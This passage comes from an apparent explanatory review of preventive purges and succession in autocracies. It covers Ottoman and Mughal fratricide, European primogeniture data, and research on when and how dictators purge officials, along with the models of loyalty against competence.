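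The defence minister, No Kwang-chol, lost his post on 29 August in a shake-up that Madden links to the scandal. CNA's *North Korea defence minister dismissed* (2026) reported that No became first vice-director of the party's munitions department. The new job was a demotion, but it still gave him a stake in the regime. Madden describes No as one of a group of officials whom Kim rotates between prominent and less visible jobs, partly to stop factions from forming.

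Pak's fate may not be known for years. Han Song-ryol, a vice foreign minister, disappeared from public life around the start of 2019, and a defected diplomat first reported his execution in 2024.

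## Dynastic histories: the killing of royal claimants

Descent alone can make someone a threat to a hereditary ruler, as it did for Kim Jong-nam. Some dynasties therefore routinely killed the ruler's brothers and nephews, including infants. These killings are the clearest preventive purges on record, because the killers often did not accuse their victims of plotting.

Kings had good reason to fear murder. The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800 and found that 15 per cent were murdered, or about ten for every thousand years of rule, according to the University of Cambridge. A king's death also put everyone else at risk. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes it as the start of a dangerous period, often with civil or foreign war, that ended only when a new ruler had established himself.

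### Ottoman fratricide

The Ottoman dynasty reigned from about 1281 to 1922 and for its first three centuries had no rule about which son should succeed. Princes governed provinces and had their own households and soldiers. When the sultan died, the winner was usually the son who first gained control of the capital, the treasury and the army. In 1402 the Central Asian conqueror Timur captured Sultan Bayezid I, whose sons then fought one another until Mehmed I won in 1413. The war nearly broke up the empire, as Executed Today recounts, and later sultans could cite it as a reason to kill their brothers immediately.

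A law code attributed to Mehmed II, the Ottoman sultan who conquered Constantinople, permits whichever son gains the throne to kill his brothers "for the sake of the order of the world". Mehmed died in 1481, but the code survives only in seventeenth-century copies, and some historians have suspected that someone else added the clause. Others accept it because it matches what sultans did. In either case, the practice was older than the code. Bayezid I had a brother killed in 1389, and Mehmed II had his infant half-brother killed when he took the throne in 1451.

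Ottoman rulers killed about 61 princes, only about 22 of whom had rebelled or conspired. Even some of those 22 may have been harmless. Selim I gave his brother Korkut a governorship. Then, according to Ekinci's *The History of Fratricide in the Ottoman Empire*, some viziers and soldiers wrote to Korkut that they wanted him on the throne. He replied favourably, Selim saw the reply, and Korkut was dead by the end of 1513. In other accounts, Selim had arranged the letters himself to test his brother. If so, the letters could reveal disloyalty that a frightened subject would normally hide, but they may also have caused it.

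The largest killing came in 1595, when Mehmed III became sultan and had 19 brothers strangled (Egorov and Sonin give the number as 16). These deaths removed almost everyone who could have replaced him. In 1603 he had his eldest son killed on suspicion of plotting, and Mehmed himself died later that year.

Fratricide probably did not make sultans much safer than other monarchs. Egorov and Sonin cite an average reign of 17 years for the Ottomans, compared with 12 for Byzantine emperors, 18 for Russian rulers, 21 for French kings and 23 for British ones.

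### The Mughal war of 1657–1659

The Mughal emperors of India also let their sons compete for the throne. When Shah Jahan took power in 1628, he ordered the deaths of a brother and several other male relatives, so his own four sons knew that the losers could be killed. In September 1657 he fell seriously ill. The eldest, Dara Shikoh, was at court and was his father's choice as successor. The other three, Shuja, Aurangzeb and Murad, governed large provinces and had armies. By the time Shah Jahan recovered, his sons were mobilising.

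Aurangzeb allied himself with Murad and promised him part of the empire. Together they defeated Dara near Agra in 1658. Aurangzeb then imprisoned his father and, within weeks, Murad. The weaker partner in the coalition example would have foreseen this betrayal and refused to join. Murad either trusted the promise or thought he would do worse alone.

Aurangzeb had his brother Dara executed in 1659 for abandoning Islam, and his brother Murad in 1661 for an old murder. A third brother, Shuja, fled to Arakan, on the coast of present-day Burma, where the local king probably had him killed. Their father, Shah Jahan, lived as a prisoner in Agra until his death in 1666. Aurangzeb could safely spare his elderly father, whose supporters had already changed sides, but a brother with his own following was more dangerous.

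Killing the losers has a serious drawback for a dynasty, because it gives every prince a reason to fight. Montesquieu, quoted in *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014), argued that men who expect prison or death if they fail to win the throne have "a far greater incentive to ambition". A prince who would have been content with a province cannot safely stay out of the war. But open competition tended to select capable commanders, and it forced princes to win over nobles across the empire. This helped the dynasty while the wars were rare, but after Aurangzeb died in 1707, the Mughals fought two wars of succession in about five years, and the empire soon began to break up.

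### Confinement instead of death

Ahmed I was 13 when he succeeded Mehmed III in 1603, and he let his brother Mustafa live. Ahmed had no children yet, and Mustafa was the only other candidate for the throne. Börekçi's *A Dynasty at the Threshold of Extinction* uses unpublished reports by the Venetian envoy Francesco Contarini to show that the dynasty came close to dying out early in Ahmed's reign. History Today's *Heads Will Roll* suggests that Ahmed was also responding to public condemnation of fratricide. Mustafa may not have seemed much of a threat. History Today gives his age as 12, but other sources put his birth in 1601 or 1602, which would make him a toddler.

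When Ahmed died in 1617, Mustafa, who was reportedly mentally ill, became sultan ahead of Ahmed's sons. The court removed him after three months, soldiers restored him in 1622, and he lost the throne again in 1623. Murad IV still had several brothers executed in the 1630s. But over the century it became customary for sultans to keep their male relatives in guarded rooms in the palace, later known as the *kafes* or "cage", and for the throne to pass to the eldest male of the dynasty.

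Confinement could replace killing because it left a prince with his claim to the throne but almost no means to rebel. He no longer governed a province, so he had no soldiers, money or clients, and the sultan's staff guarded him. He could not have children while confined, which limited the number of claimants. Succession by the eldest also gave him a reason to wait, since he might become sultan without rebelling.

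Viziers and janissaries, the sultan's infantry, also had an interest in keeping a confined prince alive, because they could remove a bad sultan more easily if they had another prince available. This made the prince a danger to the sultan. Nine reigns ended in deposition between 1618 and 1808, compared with very few in the previous three centuries. Having a spare prince made each of these depositions much easier, but the janissaries had also grown more powerful, and the treasury was often short of money to pay them.

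An Ottoman sultan was much safer when no other prince could replace him, as the reign of Mahmud II shows. In July 1808 an army entered the capital to restore Selim III, who had lost the throne the year before. The reigning sultan, Mustafa IV, ordered the deaths of Selim and his own brother Mahmud, which would have left Mustafa the last male of the dynasty. Mustafa's men killed Selim, but Mahmud escaped and became sultan. When the janissaries revolted that November, Mahmud had Mustafa killed and became the last male of the dynasty. The rebels then had no prince to put in his place, and Mahmud ruled until 1839.

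Deposed Ottoman sultans usually went back into confinement. Egorov and Sonin count 16 sultans who abdicated or were overthrown, and say that 11 died violently during or soon after their removal. They find only one survivor before 1876. That count must be too low, because Mustafa I lived for more than 15 years after his second deposition, Mehmed IV for five years after his in 1687, and Ahmed III for nearly six after his in 1730. From the seventeenth century, the Ottomans spared defeated rulers more often than Egorov and Sonin's account suggests.

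Confinement also produced rulers with no experience, whereas earlier princes had spent years running provinces. Süleyman II had been confined for 39 years when he became sultan in 1687, and he reportedly thought the men sent to fetch him had come to kill him. Ekinci blames succession by the eldest for the empire's later stagnation, but this is hard to establish because the empire also faced stronger enemies and had trouble raising taxes. Able grand viziers governed in place of weak sultans for much of the later seventeenth century, and the dynasty lasted for more than 300 years after Ahmed spared his brother.

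### Blinding, and prisoners who could still be rescued

The Safavid shahs of Persia used both confinement and blinding. Persians considered a blind man unfit to rule, so blinding a prince ended his claim without killing him. Abbas I (r. 1588–1629) had one son killed and two blinded because he feared they would replace him. He had no son left who could succeed him, so the throne went to a grandson raised in the harem. Later shahs also came to power with little knowledge of war or government. Sultan Husayn, the last to rule a strong state, surrendered his capital to an Afghan army in 1722.

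Some European rulers also blinded their rivals. Egorov and Sonin cite the historian Robert Bartlett's finding that in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries the rulers of Wales, Ireland and Gaelic Scotland still blinded, maimed and killed rivals, while English kings rarely did so to defeated opponents of high birth. These societies were neighbours and shared a religion, so neither geography nor faith explains the difference.

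A claimant who is imprisoned but not blinded can still become ruler, and imprisonment works only while his guards can keep him from his supporters. In 1741 Elizabeth, a daughter of Peter the Great, seized the Russian throne from the infant Ivan VI and locked him up. He was still a prisoner in 1762, when Catherine II overthrew her husband, Peter III, who died in her supporters' custody within days. Ivan's guards had orders to kill him if anyone tried to free him, and they did so in 1764 when an officer tried. Egorov and Sonin suggest that Elizabeth could be more merciful because she was Peter the Great's daughter, while Catherine was a German princess with no hereditary claim. This is plausible, though Elizabeth's rival was also a baby when she took power, and Catherine's were grown men.

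### The problem of naming an heir

A ruler can also reduce the danger from his relatives by naming a successor. If he names nobody, his supporters face what Kokkonen and Sundell call the coordination problem. They want to keep their positions after his death, but they can't unless they agree on who will succeed him. As he ages, they may start looking for a new ruler to serve, and some may attempt a coup so that others will rally to them.

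Naming an heir solves this but creates what John Herz called the "crown-prince problem" in 1952. The heir gains power at court and stands to benefit more than anyone from the ruler's death. The economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, inheritance by the eldest son, largely solves both problems because everyone knows who the heir is and he is young enough to wait.

Suppose that the ruler is 45, that everyone dies at 60, and that an heir who fails in a coup loses everything. A son of 23 will reign for 22 years if he waits, or for 37 if he seizes power now. He therefore gains by rebelling only if his chance of success is better than 22 in 37, or about 59 per cent. A brother of 35 will reign for only 10 years if he waits, but for 25 if he seizes power now, so he needs a chance of just over 40 per cent. A younger Ottoman or Mughal prince who expected the winner of the succession to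 kill him gained nothing by waiting, so he had reason to rebel at almost any chance of success.

The example leaves out affection, religion and the possibility that the king will change his mind about the heir. It also understates the danger that sons sometimes posed to their fathers, since an heir may grow impatient if the king lives to 80. Aurangzeb imprisoned his own father and spent much of his reign worrying about his sons.

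### The European record

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs of 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with election, in which nobles usually chose among members of a royal family, and with agnatic seniority, in which the ruler's brothers inherited before his sons. They counted a monarch as deposed if opponents at home murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

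| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign, years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age on taking the throne | 26.0 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Average age gap to successor, years | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |
| Succeeded by a son | 56% | 25% | 22% |

Kokkonen and Sundell found that monarchs under primogeniture had a 75 per cent lower risk of deposition at any point in their reigns than elected monarchs, after allowing for general changes over time. The difference was 63 per cent when they also accounted for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. In most of their comparisons, the risk was higher under agnatic seniority than under election, which suggests that an heir close in age can be worse for a ruler than no clear heir.

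Monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons. This fits the crown-prince problem but is weak evidence for it, because the deposition may explain who succeeded rather than the reverse. A king who loses his throne at 25 has had little time to raise a son, and the brother who follows him may be the man who overthrew him. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge that they measured the successor's identity only after the king had lost his throne.

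Brothers could also help a king stay in power. In *Blood is Thicker Than Water*, Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues studied the children and siblings of rulers in 27 European monarchies between 1000 and 1799. Monarchs with more of these relatives were less likely to be deposed, though this advantage faded in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries as armies and states changed. Part of the pattern may exist only because kings who lasted longer had more children, but lasting longer could not give a king more siblings in the same way.

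The finding is compatible with the Ottoman view of brothers because the two sets of brothers had different prospects. A younger brother in a kingdom with primogeniture ranked below the king's sons and could expect lands and offices if the family stayed in power, so he had reason to defend the king. An Ottoman prince had as good a claim as the sultan and could expect to be strangled. There were also more Ottoman princes, because sultans had children by many women, and each mother had reason to promote her own son. Kokkonen and Sundell, in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, argue that the Catholic Church made primogeniture easier to adopt by limiting kings to one wife.

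### Did primogeniture make kings safe?

A king who was already secure could more easily persuade his nobles to accept his son as heir, so primogeniture may have been partly a result of stability. To reduce this problem, Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state only with itself at other times. The risk of deposition was still about two thirds lower in periods of primogeniture than in periods of election. Parliaments were associated with half the risk in comparisons between states, but made no clear difference in this stricter test.

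That result depends on the 12 states that changed their rules, and a state may have changed its rule just as its kings were growing stronger for other reasons. Kokkonen and Sundell's classification could also have made primogeniture look more effective than it was. They counted a law as adopted only if a later succession followed it and the new monarch survived his first year. This sensibly excludes laws that existed only on paper, but it also excludes attempts at primogeniture that failed immediately. They applied the same test to the other rules, so it is hard to know how much this biased the comparison.

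The fates of whole states are even harder to interpret. Of the 19 states that used primogeniture throughout, 10 still existed in 1800, and foreign armies had conquered only one of the rest. All 11 that never adopted it had disappeared, nine of them by conquest. But several of those nine lay in the path of the Ottoman advance and might have fallen under any succession law. Primogeniture also seems to have made kings more vulnerable to foreign enemies for the first two or three centuries, possibly because it put children and incompetent heirs on the throne.

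These data record what happened to kings, not how many relatives they killed. Primogeniture gave a ruler less reason to fear his younger brothers, but it did not protect a child with a better claim than the ruler's. In England, the 12-year-old Edward V and his brother disappeared in the Tower of London in 1483, after their uncle took the throne as Richard III. Two years later, Henry VII defeated Richard and imprisoned another of Richard's nephews, the ten-year-old Earl of Warwick. Henry kept him in the Tower until 1499, then had him beheaded after a plot to free him.

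## Statistics on many dictatorships: when purges happen and what follows

Kokkonen and Sundell's list of monarchs includes both those who kept their thrones and those who lost them. Research on modern purges needs the same kind of list, because a historian who starts from famous purges will overlook the dictators who did not purge their generals. Political scientists have built several such lists over the past decade.

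### The data

The largest dataset, Jun Sudduth's Military Purges in Dictatorships, covers 566 leaders in 116 countries between 1965 and 2005 and records 1,007 purges. According to *Purging Militaries*, about one dictatorship in four purged its security forces in an average year, and the rate was lowest in Latin America, at 18 per cent. Most leaders never carried out a violent purge.

The dataset builds on a narrower one covering 438 leaders between 1969 and 2003. There, Sudduth counted a removal only if news reports pointed to a political reason, for example that the officer was popular with his colleagues or suspected of plotting. Leaders carried out such purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or 10 per cent. This rate is lower than in the later dataset partly because the definition is stricter.

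Two other projects follow individuals. Goldring and Matthews added a second dataset to their study of sixteen ruling bodies, tracing 289 members of 32 ruling bodies in regimes that had begun with a coup (*Brothers in Arms No Longer*, 2023). Laure Bokobza and four colleagues studied more than 23,000 cabinet ministers in 115 dictatorships between 1967 and 2016, and summarised the results in *The Morning After* on The Journal of Politics Blog. The cabinet data record which ministers left but not why, so they mix purges with ordinary retirements.

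### When rulers purge

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that a ruler should purge officers while they are temporarily unable to stage a coup, rather than when he is most afraid of one. Officers can see a purge coming, and if they are strong they will strike before it weakens them.

In Sudduth's model, a coup would succeed with probability *p*₁ now and *p*₂ later. A purge of severity *c* reduces the later chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*) but does not change the present one, because dismissed officers keep their followers for a while. The officers accept the purge if their chance later is still at least as good as their chance now, so the harshest purge they will accept is *c* = *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1. If a coup has a 10 per cent chance today and would have a 40 per cent chance next year, the ruler can cut next year's chance to 10 per cent without provoking a coup.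 If today's chance is 30 per cent, he can only cut next year's to 30, and if it is 40 or more, any purge would give the officers a reason to strike now.

The model covers a ruler who dismisses rivals gradually. It leaves out mass executions, which could weaken the elite at once, and so does little to explain Stalin's purges in 1937. Sudduth considers such executions rare and thinks only a ruler who already controls the police can carry them out.

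To test the theory, Sudduth needed moments when the elite was weak. She argues that a successful coup creates one because it shows everyone that enough armed men support the new ruler, so an officer who dislikes him will expect few allies. Over the next few years that information goes out of date, and plotting becomes more attractive again.

Sudduth used regression to compare dictators who came to power by coup with other dictators, controlling for factors including income, military spending, regime type and earlier failed coups. The figures below are derived from her estimates. A value of 2 means that a ruler who came to power by coup had twice the odds of an otherwise similar ruler who did not.

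| Year in office | Relative odds of purging | Relative odds of losing office to a coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The difference in purging is statistically significant for about the first five years, and the difference in coups is significant for about the first two years. Dictators who took office in other ways show the reverse pattern, purging least at the start, when their risk of a coup is highest. Saddam Hussein is an exception because he purged within days of inheriting the presidency, though he had already been running Iraq for years.

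Many of the people new rulers purged must have been neutral or on the winning side of the coup, so the purges were not only revenge on the old regime. Sudduth did not count the punishment of officers who had fought against the coup. When she also dropped purges of people close to the previous government, new rulers' odds of purging in their first year were still 2.4 times those of other dictators.

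Researchers disagree about whether a successful coup makes the next one less likely. Goldring and Matthews cite a 1990 study by John Londregan and Keith Poole, which found that a successful coup raises the risk of another for up to six years. One of Sudduth's own examples also fits the theory imperfectly. Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969 and dismissed three of his fellow plotters in 1970. One of them, Major Hashem al-Atta, launched a coup the next year. Al-Atta held the capital for three days, but the coup failed because other officers rallied to Nimeiry.

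### The problem of measuring coup risk

Sudduth argues more broadly that rulers purge whenever the risk of a coup is unusually low for their country, whatever the reason. Nobody can observe that risk, so she estimated it for each ruler and year using the same model that predicts who loses office to a coup. When the estimated risk was one percentage point below the country's usual level, the odds of a purge were 8 to 11 per cent higher. Rulers also purged higher-ranking officers when the estimated risk was lower.

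This test is weaker than it looks because the estimate of risk depends partly on how the ruler came to power and how long he has held it, so the result partly repeats the finding about coups. The estimate also depends on the military budget. Countries with larger budgets have fewer successful coups and more purges, perhaps because a bigger army has more officers to remove and attracts more reporters. Sudduth's final comparison does not control for the budget separately, so large armies may explain some of the apparent effect of low risk.

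Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, used a different estimate of coup risk and found the opposite. In their data, dictators replaced more of their ministers when risk was high, although the effect disappeared when the researchers compared each leader only with himself at other times. They estimated risk mainly from how many coup attempts a country had had and how recently, so a ruler who had just defeated a coup counted as being in great danger. Sudduth would consider him unusually safe because the plotters have lost, so both studies could be describing the same rulers.

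The evidence that rulers purge soon after taking power by coup is therefore stronger than the evidence that they purge whenever risk is low. Even the first finding does not show that rulers purge because officers are weak. Officers may leave a new ruler alone because he has just given them what they wanted.

### Whom rulers purge

In the sixteen ruling bodies that Goldring and Matthews studied, rulers purged 32 per cent of the members who were there when the regime began and 11 per cent of those who joined later. The founders had bargained for their posts while the ruler still needed them, had then filled whole ministries with their own followers, and knew from experience which colleagues would keep a secret. Later members usually owed their jobs to the ruler. The difference in purge rates remained when Goldring and Matthews controlled for age, military background and type of regime. They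 found little sign that rulers purged founders mainly in the early years, so a founder who survived the first purges was not necessarily safe.

The second dataset singles out people who had helped to lead the coup that created the regime.

| Background | Part in the coup | Members | Purged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military or security | Leading | 82 | 14 | 17% |
| Military or security | Minor or none | 114 | 4 | 4% |
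| Civilian | Leading | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Civilian | Minor or none | 84 | 12 | 14% |

Officers who had not led the coup were the safest group, which suggests that rulers do not simply remove whoever commands troops. Goldring and Matthews argue that a ruler who has seized power by force needs the army to deal with protesters and foreign enemies, so he removes an officer mainly when that officer has shown he is willing to overthrow a government. These purges are preventive, since the victims had acted against a previous ruler rather than the current one. In the fullest model, the difference in risk between officers who had led the coup and those who had not is statistically significant, although it rests on only 18 purges.

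Past plotting is also an imperfect guide to future danger. After the Iraqi coup of 1968, President al-Bakr pushed out the two generals who had led it with him, Hardan al-Tikriti and Salih Ammash. Saddam Hussein eventually took al-Bakr's place. Goldring and Matthews do not count Saddam as a leading plotter because he had commanded no significant forces.

After a failed coup, a ruler knows more about who wanted him gone. Bokobza and her colleagues found that dictators replaced an extra 8 to 11 per cent of the cabinet in the following year, or two or three ministers in a cabinet of 25. The ministers most likely to lose their jobs held the defence or foreign portfolio or a high post such as vice-president, especially if they were new or came from outside the ruler's party. Long-serving ministers with minor portfolios were no more likely than usual to be replaced.

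Oswald and colleagues reran this analysis with different software and statistical methods and got largely the same results. The increase in turnover was no longer statistically significant when they added measures of coup-proofing to the model with the most controls. The increase is still one of the better-tested findings on purges, but it doesn't show whether rulers were following evidence from the failed plot or using the plot as an excuse to remove powerful, uninvolved ministers.

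### Dismissal, prison or death

Goldring and Matthews also recorded the harshest punishment received within three years by each of the 91 people purged from the sixteen ruling bodies.

| Punishment | Founders | Later arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond removal | 12 | 16 |
| Exile | 9 | 1 |
| Prison or house arrest | 23 | 8 |
| Execution | 2 | 20 |

They argue that prison is the safest way for a ruler to deal with a dangerous rival. A rival who goes free or into exile can use his connections against the ruler, and killing him may convince the rest of the elite that they are next. If he is imprisoned, his followers gradually find new patrons, and the ruler can still pardon him. In Angola, President Agostinho Neto expelled his interior minister, Nito Alves, from the Politburo but left him free during an investigation. In 1977 Alves's supporters attempted a coup and killed seven senior hostages,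 and Neto then had Alves executed.

The three-year limit affects this result. Zinoviev, Kamenev, Bukharin and Rykov all sat on the Politburo when the Soviet Union was founded in December 1922. They had lost their seats by the end of 1930, and Stalin had them shot between 1936 and 1938, too late to be counted as executions in the data. Adding them would raise the number of executed founders from two to six. Later arrivals would still have been much more likely to be executed, but prison or exile sometimes ended in execution too.

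In *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, a later article for general readers, Goldring and Matthews go further, saying that leaders who execute challengers often face coups or assassination attempts. Macías of Equatorial Guinea fits that description, but Stalin and Saddam Hussein executed many colleagues and never fell to a coup. The data on the sixteen ruling bodies cannot settle the matter because they record what happened to the victims rather than to the rulers.

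### Why strong elites fail to resist

Officers too weak to fight have to accept a purge, but it is harder to explain why powerful elites also let rulers sideline them, as the Indonesian army did under Suharto. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) attributes this to free riding. Everyone in the ruling coalition is safer if somebody stops the ruler, but whoever tries may be imprisoned or killed. If several people could stop the ruler, each is tempted to leave it to the others.

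The volunteer's dilemma is a standard illustration. Suppose any one general can stop the ruler, stopping him is worth 10 to each general, and whoever acts loses 4. A lone general will always act. If there are several, each will act only sometimes, with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting. The chance that nobody acts is then 16 per cent with two generals and 36 per cent with ten. This problem did not arise in the earlier coalition example because the winners lost nothing by eliminating someone.

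The 2026 article tests the idea on dictatorships since 1946, measuring resistance by coups that replace the leader but keep the regime. Where the ruling party was stronger, the army attempted fewer of these coups, and where the army was stronger, the party attempted fewer. Party coups were about 12 per cent more likely when the army was one standard deviation more mechanised, a typical difference between cases. Tanks and armoured vehicles are awkward to use in a sudden coup, so party leaders have less reason to expect a mechanised army to act for them.

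Distrust could produce much the same pattern. A general may hold back because he fears the party will side with the ruler, and the article acknowledges that the two explanations are hard to separate. The data also do not record each attempt by a ruler to take more power. A country with a strong party and a strong army may have few coups because its ruler has been careful not to provoke either.

### Does purging protect the ruler?

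Some purges fail. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who kept most of the army's support and overthrew him in 1971. In October 1999 Nawaz Sharif, the elected prime minister of Pakistan, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. The army refused to obey the replacement and took control within 17 hours. President João Bernardo Vieira of Guinea-Bissau dismissed his chief of staff, Ansumane Mané, in 1998. Mané rebelled, and Vieira lost power the following year.

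Across many countries, Sudduth found no clear effect of purging on a ruler's chance of losing office to a coup. She estimated that purging goes with about 50 per cent higher odds of this, but the data are compatible with odds anywhere from a fifth lower to nearly three times as high, so they fall well short of showing that purges make no difference.

Other results are more favourable to purging. Goldring and Matthews cite work by Malcolm Easton and Randolph Siverson as initial evidence that purges lengthen a dictator's time in office, though that work covers only purges that follow a failed coup. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016), in *Military purges and the recurrence of civil conflict*, studied dictatorships that had already had a civil conflict. In the year after a ruler purged top officers or security ministers, the risk of renewed fighting was 75 per cent lower than after a year without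 a purge. Purges in general had no clear effect. Braithwaite and Sudduth suggest that rebels who see a ruler dismiss a powerful general conclude that he is strong and decide not to fight. But if the ruler is in fact strong, his strength might have deterred the rebels even without the purge.

### Counterbalancing

Researchers have better evidence on counterbalancing, which means using a second armed force to check the army. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, combined data on many countries with sixteen case studies. She found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had counterbalanced, mainly because some soldiers had a reason to resist. A presidential guard will fight if it expects the plotters to disband it, while an ordinary regiment may wait to see who wins. But rulers who counterbalanced did not face fewer coup attempts.

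Counterbalancing the military with a rival force makes a ruler safer once a coup has begun, but creating that force can provoke a coup because officers resent losing money and status to it. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, reports that a coup attempt is more likely in the year after a ruler creates such a force. This may be partly because rulers create these forces when they already expect trouble. According to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin also argues that rival forces make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war, since each side has troops.

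Sudduth's test counts only coups that removed a ruler, not failed attempts. If a purge made officers angry enough to attempt more coups but less able to succeed, her figures would show little change.

### Rulers who would have survived anyway

If Sudduth is right that rulers purge when it is safe, simply comparing rulers who purge with those who do not will make purging look safer than it is. Suppose there are 100 strong rulers and 100 weak ones. A strong ruler has a 10 per cent chance of losing power to a coup whether he purges or not. A weak ruler has a 40 per cent chance if he leaves his generals alone and a 60 per cent chance if he purges them. Most weak rulers know this and do not purge.

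| | Strong rulers | Lost power | Weak rulers | Lost power | Share of all who lost power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purged | 80 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 16% |
| Did not purge | 20 | 2 | 90 | 36 | 35% |

Rulers who purged were less than half as likely to fall as those who did not, even though purging helped none of them and harmed weak rulers. Controlling for income or regime type corrects this misleading comparison only if those measures capture a ruler's strength, much of which lies in private loyalties that no dataset records.

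The most dangerous purges are the most likely to be missing from the data. If a ruler decides not to dismiss a general because the army would revolt, that decision does not appear in the data as a purge. Obote had been trying to weaken Amin but never managed to remove him, so the episode counts as a coup but may not count as a purge.

*Purging Militaries* finds that violent purges were much more frequent among military and rebel leaders who stayed in power for more than ten years than among such leaders in general. Either time in power made them able to purge violently, or they were unusually strong from the start. Repeated purging did not make them invulnerable. Moussa Traoré of Mali and Maaouya Ould Sid'Ahmed Taya of Mauritania each purged the military more than seven times and ruled for about two decades before their own soldiers overthrew them.

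Failed coups may partly solve the problem, because whether a coup succeeds can depend on luck, such as the weather or a poor telephone connection. A ruler who survives by luck is not necessarily stronger than one who falls. This helps researchers find out whether failed coups cause purges, but not whether the purges then protect the ruler. A failed coup also exposes plotters and frightens others, and either effect could keep him in power without a purge. To isolate the effect of purges, researchers would need to compare rulers who purged after a failed coup with rulers who survived similar coups and were equally strong afterwards but did not purge.

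## Careers and battlefields: choosing loyalty over competence

A ruler can avoid having to purge able people later by never appointing them. Scholars call the choice between able but dangerous subordinates and weak but safe ones the loyalty–competence tradeoff.

### Why ability is dangerous

According to Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Egorov and Sonin's 2011 article *Dictators and Their Viziers* contained the first formal model of the tradeoff between loyalty and competence. In the model, a vizier, or chief minister, watches for threats to the ruler. When he sees one, he can warn the ruler, or he can hide it and collect a reward from the rival who takes over. An able vizier is better at judging whether the ruler is in danger, so he runs less risk of betraying a ruler who survives and punishes him.

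This example uses formulas from a later version of the model, in Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026). Suppose a ruler is in danger in 20 years out of 100, and survives a dangerous year only if he takes burdensome precautions. An able vizier judges 95 per cent of years correctly. He sees danger in 23 of the 100 years and is right about 19 of them. A mediocre vizier judges 80 per cent correctly, so he sees danger in 32 years and is right about only 16.

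Suppose an able vizier and a mediocre one each earn 1 for an honest warning and lose 9 if they hide a threat and the ruler survives. When the able vizier sees danger, he is 83 per cent sure of it, and he will betray the ruler for any reward above about 3.1. The mediocre vizier is only 50 per cent sure, so he would need a reward above 11. A rival can offer 6 in one year out of four and nothing in the others.

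| In 100 years | Able vizier | Mediocre vizier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers he fails to see | 1 | 4 |
| Dangers he sees but hides | 4.75 | 0 |
| Years in which the ruler falls | 5.75 | 4 |
| Years of needed precautions | 14.25 | 16 |
| Years of needless precautions | 3 | 16 |

The mediocre vizier keeps the ruler safer but wastes a lot of the ruler's money. In this example, the ruler should prefer him only if losing power is more than about 8.4 times as bad as paying for a year of precautions.

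Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, gives a different reason to avoid able people. In this model, a subordinate decides how much to do to keep the ruler in power while also doing another job, such as running the economy. If the ruler falls, the next one may hire him. A skilled minister can expect to be useful to any government, so he has less reason to defend the current one. Rulers who value economic performance hire abler ministers and lose power sooner. Patient rulers hire incompetent ministers more often because they care more about staying in office longer.

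The two models differ on which abilities are dangerous. A gifted economist who knows nothing about plots is no threat in the first model, but in the second he is less loyal than a bad economist.

In both, the main danger to the ruler is an outside rival. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a model in which the chief minister can seize power. In it, most rulers choose a deputy of middling ability, as Stalin did with Molotov. An able ruler can risk appointing an able deputy, as Kemal Atatürk of Turkey could with İsmet İnönü. A ruler who doubts that he would win a contest for power may have no regular deputy. Idi Amin, for example, often served as his own defence minister.

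### How repression worsens advice

In the Killing Game, a ruler who executes a defeated rival can expect to be executed if he loses power himself. Egorov and Sonin (2023) added a vizier to a similar game. A ruler who has killed a rival has more to lose, so he cares more about his vizier's loyalty and chooses a less able one.

In the vizier example, suppose a ruler can expect to survive losing power and perhaps return to office, so losing it is 6 times as bad for him as a year of precautions. He does better with the able vizier. If he has killed a rival and losing power is now 12 times as bad as a year of precautions, he does better with the mediocre vizier, though he then makes the wrong choice in 20 years out of 100 instead of about 9.

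In the full model, advisers are at least as competent in the sparing equilibrium as in any other, and they are least competent where every winner kills. Egorov and Sonin add that a ruler can risk appointing more competent advisers if he forms a council, because a traitor may then need a second adviser to join him. A council protects the ruler only if he takes precautions whenever either adviser warns him. If he relaxes after one reassuring report, a single traitor can still bring him down.

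Egorov and Sonin want to explain disasters such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine. But in the vizier example, the extra mistakes are all needless precautions, whereas these decisions were reckless. They argue that advisers chosen for loyalty also give bad advice when the ruler's survival is not at stake. Putin's case makes this plausible, since he gave high office to as many as seven of his former bodyguards and, before invading Ukraine, ignored experts who did not fully support the invasion. But the model does not cover such decisions, and a list of disasters leaves out repressive rulers who had weak advisers and blundered less badly.

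One apparent exception is Francisco Franco of Spain, who brought in able economic reformers in 1957, nearly two decades after he won power. Egorov and Sonin point out that repression had fallen drastically by then, which is what their theory requires.

### Evidence from careers

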